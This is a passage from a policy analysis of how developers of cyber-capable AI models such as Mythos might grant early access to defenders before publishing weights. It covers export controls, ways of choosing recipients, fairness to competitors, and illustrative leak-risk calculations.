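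The Commerce Department made its first exception on June 26. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (Business Times, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again. The letter granting the exception also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Without that clause, an American browser maker, for example, would have had to bar its Canadian engineers from using the model.

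On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. An 18-day order issued on the first day of a 30-day window would leave allied defenders 12 days, and it would outlast a two-week window like Z.ai's.

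Export rules do treat unpublished weights differently from published ones. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* works through the law, which gives a different answer for each form of access:

| What the foreign recipient gets | How US export rules probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Unpublished weights, sent abroad | An export |
| Unpublished weights, given to a foreign national in the US | A "deemed export" to that person's home country |
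| Hosted access | Disputed, because the user sees answers but never the weights |
| Published weights | Generally exempt, like other widely distributed software |

An early access window falls almost entirely under the first three rows. Weights are still unpublished the day before their promised release, and a recipient that has agreed to keep them secret can't claim they are widely available.

Not every export needs a license. The Biden administration created a control category for the weights of advanced closed models, which left out published weights because nobody can contain them. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. A developer can therefore probably send unpublished weights to the British government without a license, unless it gets a letter like Anthropic's. Such a letter can take effect within hours. Before inviting foreign recipients, the developer should ask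 the Commerce Department to confirm in writing that it won't need a license.

Hosted access is legally safer than sharing weights, and it makes the weights harder to leak. According to Harvard Law Review, it is a stretch to treat a model's answers as a release of the underlying technology, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar argument. But Anthropic had to cut off its users while the question was unresolved, so a strong legal argument wouldn't have preserved allied defenders' access during a 30-day window.

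### Drawing the line

According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the August framework leaves unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, so it gives an open-weight developer no guidance on this question. Existing alliances, which seem a natural cutoff for sharing, differ greatly in size. The table assumes one agency per government and applies the invented leak rates used earlier, 0.5 percent for each recipient holding the weights and 0.05 percent for hosted access.

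| Group | Governments besides the US | Chance of a leak if each holds the weights | Chance with hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 4 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| NATO | 31 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Five Eyes, NATO and the EU combined | 37 | 17% | 1.8% |

If a developer with 50 recipients gave the weights to all 31 NATO governments as well, the expected cost of leaks would rise by about $34 million, on the earlier assumptions about harm. Giving those governments hosted accounts instead would add about $3.6 million. The real risk would vary widely between agencies, and it would rise if the agencies passed access on to their own operators. Admitting NATO itself, as Anthropic reportedly did, adds only one recipient, but NATO mainly defends its own networks, so this would do little to protect a Portuguese hospital, for example.

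Alliance membership is also a poor predictor of who can fix flaws. India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland belong to none of the three groups, but all four were on the reported Glasswing list. Anthropic said it chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and such code exists in many countries outside NATO.

The Five Eyes are the easiest group to trust with secrets because their agencies already share intelligence, but they also have the strongest interest in keeping software flaws secret to use for spying. The NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate defend networks and also break into foreign ones, and Canada's Centre for Cyber Security is part of the country's electronic spy agency. Britain's GCHQ published its process for deciding which flaws to disclose in 2018 and says it starts from a presumption of disclosure, but outsiders can't check individual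 decisions. Five governments using the same model to find flaws could each keep a different one secret until the weights are released publicly.

Germany and France have civilian cybersecurity agencies outside their foreign intelligence services, which somewhat reduces this conflict. Where there is a choice of agencies, a developer should prefer the one that defends networks and require it to report flaws directly to suppliers. RUSI recommends applying ordinary security principles to government access, such as granting only the access a task requires and setting an end date. An allied tester could, for example, use a hosted account that closes on publication day, when the agency can download the model itself.

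### When the developer is French or Chinese

The French developer Mistral included an American defender, the contractor Booz Allen, in its October preview. It didn't say which countries' public authorities could use the less restricted version. If Mistral had to choose, it would probably put French agencies first, given Mensch's views on dependence. American agencies would then be asking a foreign company for access, and a record of shutting out European partners wouldn't help them. The European Commission said in response to the June controls that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

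American defenders have much less reason to expect early access from a Chinese developer. The known early users of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 include Chinese security teams, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government could therefore learn of some flaws found during a Chinese early-access period before American users have a patch. The August framework doesn't solve this problem because developers take part voluntarily, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that "China doesn't care about that."

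Even if Z.ai invited an American company, the company would find it hard to accept. The US put Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, so a company that uploaded unpublished source code to Z.ai's servers would probably need an export license. Few would want to show a Chinese developer their code anyway. For these releases, American defenders will have to prepare with the best closed models they can already use. They can also benefit if the developer reports the flaws it finds to maintainers, because a patch for one of the 269 projects that Z.ai and its partners searched protects American users as well as Chinese ones.

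### Sharing the model, or only results and fixes

A developer could share its test results with allied governments but give the model itself to software suppliers. A patch from an American supplier protects its French customers even if the French government has no access to the model. For commercial software used in many countries, most of the benefit reaches allies through such patches.

Allies can do little with test results alone. In the weeks after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them the model. Australian officials and financial regulators then told organizations to strengthen their security, which was good advice but didn't identify any flaws to fix. Foreign banks and regulators asked Anthropic for access or for briefings on the actual vulnerabilities. But unfixed flaws are more sensitive than test scores, and sharing a long list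 of these flaws with 37 governments would create a risk of leaks.

Fixes from abroad also don't cover software that only one country uses. No American supplier will search Estonia's digital identity system or the programs that British hospitals wrote for themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an allied agency maintains systems with 50 serious flaws, that early access raises the share it fixes by 10 percentage points, and that each unfixed flaw carries $200,000 of expected harm. The benefit is $1 million, which is more than the $117,000 expected cost of adding one hosted account but less than the $1.2 million cost of sending the weights.

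An ally with no such code and few testers would gain little from an account. It would still need to know how capable the model is, when the weights will come out, and which widely used products to update first. The developer should send this information itself, since allies can't count on CAISI to publish it.

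## Who selects the recipients, and fairness to those left out

If a developer gives Siemens early access but not Schneider Electric, it favors one of two competing controller makers. Both companies' customers need protection, but only Siemens can tell buyers that it has already searched its products for vulnerabilities with the new model. Companies left out will want to know who decided and why. In 2026 developers mostly chose the recipients themselves, by invitation or application. A developer can also choose jointly with the government or follow a published rule.

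| | Developer invites | Applicants prove identity and purpose | Government and developer choose | Published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Executive Order 14409 | The linux-distros mailing list |
| Application | Private contact with the company | Online form | No procedure in the order | Message to a public mailing list |
| Checks | Importance of the code, security requirements | Identity, business details, intended use | No criteria in the order | Nine published criteria |
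| Duties | Defensive use, sharing lessons | Approved uses only, no resale, reporting misuse | Left to the parties | Secrecy, use only for fixes, help running the list |
| Refusal and appeal | No published procedure | Developer's discretion | No enforceable right | Open discussion of each request |

### Invitation by the developer

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members itself. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Fortune (2026) reported that partners were to use the model for defense and share what they learned.

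Choosing recipients by invitation is fast, which matters when the early-access window lasts 30 days. But Anthropic's announcements mention no application form, no deadline for an answer and no appeal. Organizations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Large companies with existing contacts at Anthropic presumably had an advantage, while a company that makes pumps for a rural utility may not have known whom to contact.

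By June, more than 200 companies and governments had access. Anthropic said the new members came partly from industries underrepresented in its first group, including communications and hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. A company still waiting therefore could not find out whether a competitor was already using the model.

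### Application with proof of identity and purpose

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August the program has had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue covers work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds simulated attacks and exploit development, and requires separate approval and stronger verification.

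An organization fills in a form about itself and its intended use, then passes an identity check. The Japanese version of the form, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, lists the terms. Participants may use the models only for approved defensive work, may not share or resell access without written consent, and must report suspected misuse immediately. A participant that breaks the terms must cover other people's claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and the terms provide no appeal. These terms may deter a three-person security firm that doesn't have a large bank's lawyers to assess the risk.

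OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these checks won't prevent all misuse. A developer that sends out weights can't later use its logs to catch a dishonest recipient, so it would need stricter checks before admitting anyone.

Anthropic has been more specific about the evidence it wants. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual can apply for Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, with a government photo ID. For Red Team Access, a testing firm normally shows an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report or client reference. This is a sensible way to avoid excluding capable firms because they are small.

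Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. Anthropic mentions appeals for its separate identity check, but the program's instructions list only reapplication. Even if Anthropic met its target both times, a firm first refused Red Team Access would need 35 days to get in (two 14-day reviews and the seven-day wait), which is longer than a 30-day window. This delay is another reason to finish approvals before the window opens.

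Applications reach more defenders than invitations do because anyone can apply. Even so, the first participants OpenAI named were familiar organizations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participating organizations in April. Eight were large financial companies, and five had been Glasswing launch partners nine days earlier. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits through its grant program, whose first recipients included specialist security firms.

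### A joint choice by government and developer

The executive order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together. As the law firm A&O Shearman points out, its text in the Federal Register gives no criteria for the choice. It also doesn't explain how to apply.

When a developer and the government select recipients jointly, officials can draw on intelligence the developer lacks, but it is hard to hold anybody responsible for a refusal. The company can blame the government, and the government can say its reasons are classified. Reviews may also have no deadline. For example, Anthropic sets no target time for Specialized Access, the tier it reviews jointly with the government.

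An open-weight developer falls outside the August framework but can get most of its benefit while still choosing the recipients itself. It can ask officials to nominate defenders and warn it about unsafe applicants, then apply its own published criteria.

### A published rule: the linux-distros list

The private linux-distros mailing list is an older example of selection by rule, from the disclosure of software flaws. Many organizations package the Linux operating system in their own versions, called distributions, and a flaw in shared code can affect all of them. Their security teams learn of some flaws through the list before the public does, so that they can prepare fixes.

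Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out who may join. A distribution needs users outside its own organization and at least a year's public record of fixing flaws, with fixes released within 10 days of each flaw becoming public. According to the page, if a distribution takes "ages" to fix things, its users gain little from advance notice. Members must also help run the list. A current member, or an unaffiliated person who has been active in the community for years, must vouch for at least one of the people joining.

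Applicants to the private linux-distros list make their case on a public mailing list. In January 2014, one applicant asked how to join so they could hear about flaws in the Linux kernel (rf, 2014, *linux-distros membership*). The host replied that the applicant was probably overestimating what membership would bring. The reply was discouraging, but anybody could read it and disagree.

The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, preferably fewer than seven. Members may use a report only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect essential systems of their own. They may not disclose the flaw to their customers or even to the rest of their company. When the secrecy ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too.

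Someone also has to enforce these rules. In *Request for linux-distros list membership* (Solar Designer, 2014), the list's host announced that he had added a representative of Amazon's Linux distribution and asked members to help enforce the rules, saying he had never volunteered to be "the (only) policeman". That day he had sent three messages asking for disclosure dates on particular flaws to stay within the limit.

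Judging suppliers by their past repairs would work well for open weights. A developer could ask each supplier how quickly it released fixes for its last 10 serious flaws and check the answers against public records. Vouching would work less well, because a controller manufacturer may have no contacts at the software companies already on the list.

The 14-day limit is harder to apply to early model access. People reporting a Linux kernel flaw have to tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before they write to the list, so distributions mostly package a patch that already exists, whereas a defender with a new model has to find the flaw first. The rule on use is also harder to apply, because a model is useful for much more than one repair.

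### Spectre and Meltdown

The disclosure of two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, followed no such membership rule. The flaws could let one program read another's secrets, even on a server shared by several companies. Google's Project Zero told Intel about them in June 2017 and, after consulting the companies working on fixes, chose January 9, 2018 for public disclosure. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said a core group of companies developed the fixes. Intel then told selected computer makers and cloud providers, which had to test and install them. SC Magazine reports that AMD and Arm, two other chip designers, had informed Amazon, Microsoft and Apple of the flaws.

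The news leaked on January 3, six days early, and the US government's cyber response team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws only then. Intel said it hadn't needed to tell US authorities earlier because hackers had not exploited the flaws, but current and former officials were concerned about national security, according to Reuters (2018).

Intel said in its defense that infrastructure operators couldn't have helped to write the fixes, and that telling more people would have made a leak more likely. It also said that significant fixes were already in place by the time of the leak. This is close to the admission rule for weights, under which a recipient's fixes have to justify its leak risk. But Intel's argument gives little weight to the time it takes to install a patch. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018)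 quotes a letter from the chairmen of two congressional committees, John Thune and Greg Walden, who wrote that companies which "need to test patches extensively" face greater risks without timely notice. A cloud company that nobody had told in advance had to start preparing on January 3, when Amazon and Microsoft had already had time to prepare.

An open-weight developer can avoid that unfairness with little effort by announcing the publication date to everyone, so that companies without early access can schedule staff and tests.

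A model developer would find it harder to choose recipients the way Intel did. The flaws in that case were in processors, so the chipmakers could work out who had to write the fixes. A model may find flaws in almost anyone's code, and the developer won't know whose until someone has searched. Leaving out the government would also be harder to justify, because agencies maintain software that no supplier can repair for them.

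### The IAPS framework

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out criteria that cover many kinds of defender. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarizes the framework. A developer assesses what its model can do, decides what it wants defenders to achieve, and ranks the possible recipients. It then chooses one of three approaches:

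| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Everybody, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, often in tiers |
| Deny by default | Abilities matching those of state hackers | A few selected defenders under close control |

A developer that opens an early access window manages access at first, then switches to promoting it by publishing the weights. The switch makes sense if repairs during the window, or the arrival of equally capable open models, have made publication less dangerous. If the model's abilities call for denial by default, 30 days of patching are unlikely to change that, and the developer should reconsider whether to publish the weights at all.

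IAPS ranks defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity is a defender's ability to keep the model secure and use it. Criticality depends on how many people and other organizations rely on the defender. At a minimum, recipients should have moderately good security, no history of malicious behavior or major regulatory violations, a way to monitor how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents.

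Organizations that are both critical and skilled, such as operating system makers and large cloud companies, get access first, along with critical organizations that need help to use a model, such as utilities. Security researchers and others who are skilled but less critical come next. An open-weight developer could use the same ranking, but should send patches or offer hosted access to critical utilities whose security is too weak to protect the weights.

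IAPS treats market share as one sign of criticality, which again favors the largest companies. But it warns that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and invite legal action.

In its 2026 proposal, IAPS argues that developers can't correct this alone, because they see too little of the threats and focus on access more than on use. It wants the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council to lead a task force that identifies where government and infrastructure most need capable models. The budget office and the cyber director would then negotiate access with developers for federal agencies, contractors and outside organizations. The agreements would cover both current and future models.

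IAPS also wants agencies to search the software that the government maintains itself, which programs like Glasswing leave out, and to consider cheaper models, since Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. These cheaper models could be open-weight. But the proposal would give the White House a large say in which outside organizations get access. Systems most critical to national security would come first, and the task force would have to decide how that rule applies to, say, two competing makers of hospital software.

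### How early access can favor one competitor

Security vendors have the most obvious commercial use for a model they receive early. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber models into their products. An executive at Akamai, another partner, says on OpenAI's partner page that Akamai is looking at ways to improve the security of its products with the model. Customers benefit from better products, but vendors without the model may lose customers to vendors that have it.

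Cloud companies that receive the weights early can prepare to sell the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners and also offered other participants access to Mythos Preview through their clouds, at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) read and $125 per million written. Anthropic decides who may host its closed models in any case, but anyone may host an open-weight model under a suitable license. A cloud company with early access to the weights could therefore have a paid service running on publication day, when its competitors are only starting to download them.

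Rival developers chosen as recipients can study the model. Google was a launch partner in Glasswing even though its Gemini models compete with Claude. A rival with hosted access can see how the model solves problems, and one with the weights can also examine the model's internals and fine-tune its own version.

All three advantages should fade sooner with open weights, because every competitor can download the model after publication. But customers who sign a two-year contract during the first week won't switch when a slower host catches up. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a host needs 10 days to prepare its service and that customers sign contracts worth $500,000 a day in the meantime. Early access could be worth up to $5 million to a host that is ready on publication day, even if it fixes no flaws. A developer should therefore expect some applicants to describe their commercial preparation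 as defensive work.

### Two criticisms and the developers' replies

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tiered access lets a company or a regulator pick winners and losers. It says that small defenders lose out and that companies spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to gain favor instead of on research and security, while attackers can use open models. R Street cites the security company Aisle, which found that all eight models it tested could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

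Aisle gave the models the relevant code, however, which made the task easier than finding the flaw in a whole operating system. R Street also reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 66.6 percent for the public model Opus 4.6. So the excluded defenders lacked some useful capability, though public models could do part of the same work. The disagreement is smaller with open weights, because everyone eventually gets the access R Street wants. The remaining question is whether the fixes made during the window justify a few weeks of unequal access.

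In a paper from Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees accept early access but object to private selection, which they call "de facto market gatekeeping". They argue that no developer knows every technology that infrastructure relies on, so whole sectors may go unprotected. Excluded companies have to guess whether they were left out because of risk, relevance or relationships. Comcast has an interest here because it runs communications networks, one of the areas that Glasswing's first group covered poorly, but that gap also supports the argument.

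Aspen Digital wants public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets and enforces the terms. It models these rules on the disclosure of software flaws, where everybody can know the procedure while the flaws stay secret. Aspen Digital does not ask for a new licensing regime, and an open-weight developer could answer most of these questions on one web page.

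Anthropic replies to such complaints that wider access needs stronger safeguards. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for general release. It promised to keep expanding Glasswing, and its October verification program now takes applications. OpenAI says that cyber tools should reach defenders broadly but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to Axios, both companies also have a financial reason, because selective access lets them make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

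A developer that will soon publish its weights can't rely on the argument from safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer can justify a delay only by what the selected defenders will fix before publication.

### Remedies and their effect on leaks

**Limits on use.** Anthropic's verification program covers only a member's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves each service or product for customers. OpenAI's government program bans general commercial product development. An open-weight developer could likewise forbid recipients to use its model to launch products, sell hosting or train other models before publication. Such a ban adds no leak risk, but it works much better with hosted access, where logs can show what a recipient did. A vendor with the weights on its own machines could prepare a product in secret and launch it on publication day.

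A complete ban on work for customers would hurt the small operators that depend on security providers. As a compromise, a developer could draw on Anthropic's rules and allow managed services during the window while still forbidding new products. In a managed service, the provider's staff use the model and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work.

**Equal terms within a sector.** If the developer admits one maker of industrial controllers, it could offer the same terms to all the others that meet its security requirements. This addresses the complaint about competitors but lengthens the list of recipients. At the invented rate of 0.5 percent per recipient, giving the weights to 12 manufacturers instead of one would raise the chance of at least one leak from 0.5 to 5.8 percent. With hosted access at 0.05 percent each, the chance for all 12 would be 0.6 percent.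 Equal treatment therefore adds much less risk if competitors get hosted accounts rather than the weights.

**Published criteria and lists.** Publishing the selection criteria has almost no downside and doesn't help a thief, but naming the recipients before the public release shows a thief where to look. The developer could publish the number of recipients in each sector at the start and their names on the day it releases the weights, when theft no longer matters. Glasswing's critics would have had to wait indefinitely for the names under this approach, because Mythos Preview had no publication date.

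Each rejected applicant should get a reason and a quick review by someone who didn't make the original decision. An applicant rejected for poor account security might fix the problem in a day if it knew the reason.

**Widening or rotating access.** Adding recipients during the window lets in organizations that the developer overlooked, but it also creates more places from which the weights can leak. Rotating access among groups may not avoid this added risk. Suppose four groups of 50 organizations each get the weights for a quarter of the window. If every group deleted the weights at the end of its turn, the chance of a leak would be about 22 percent, the same as if one group of 50 held them throughout. If every group kept its copies until publication, the chance would be 47 percent. The developer can't easily check whether a recipient has deleted every copy. Hosted accounts avoid this problem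 because the developer can close them.

A quarter of a 30-day window is also too short for most suppliers to write a patch. Rotating access between releases makes more sense, so that a supplier that missed one window could have priority in the next. Organizations that fix the most widely used software should probably keep their places in every release.

A fixed end date for early access, announced in advance, limits every recipient's advantage, and outsiders know when they will get the model. It adds no leak risk, but some serious flaws may still be unpatched when the date arrives. The developer could keep the right to postpone the date once, for everyone and with a public reason, as long as the weights haven't leaked.

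If the developer decides not to publish, the recipients' special access should still end on the planned date. Otherwise, organizations that joined for a 30-day window would keep exclusive use of a model their competitors may never get. The developer would then have to run the arrangement as a closed program and open it to new applicants.
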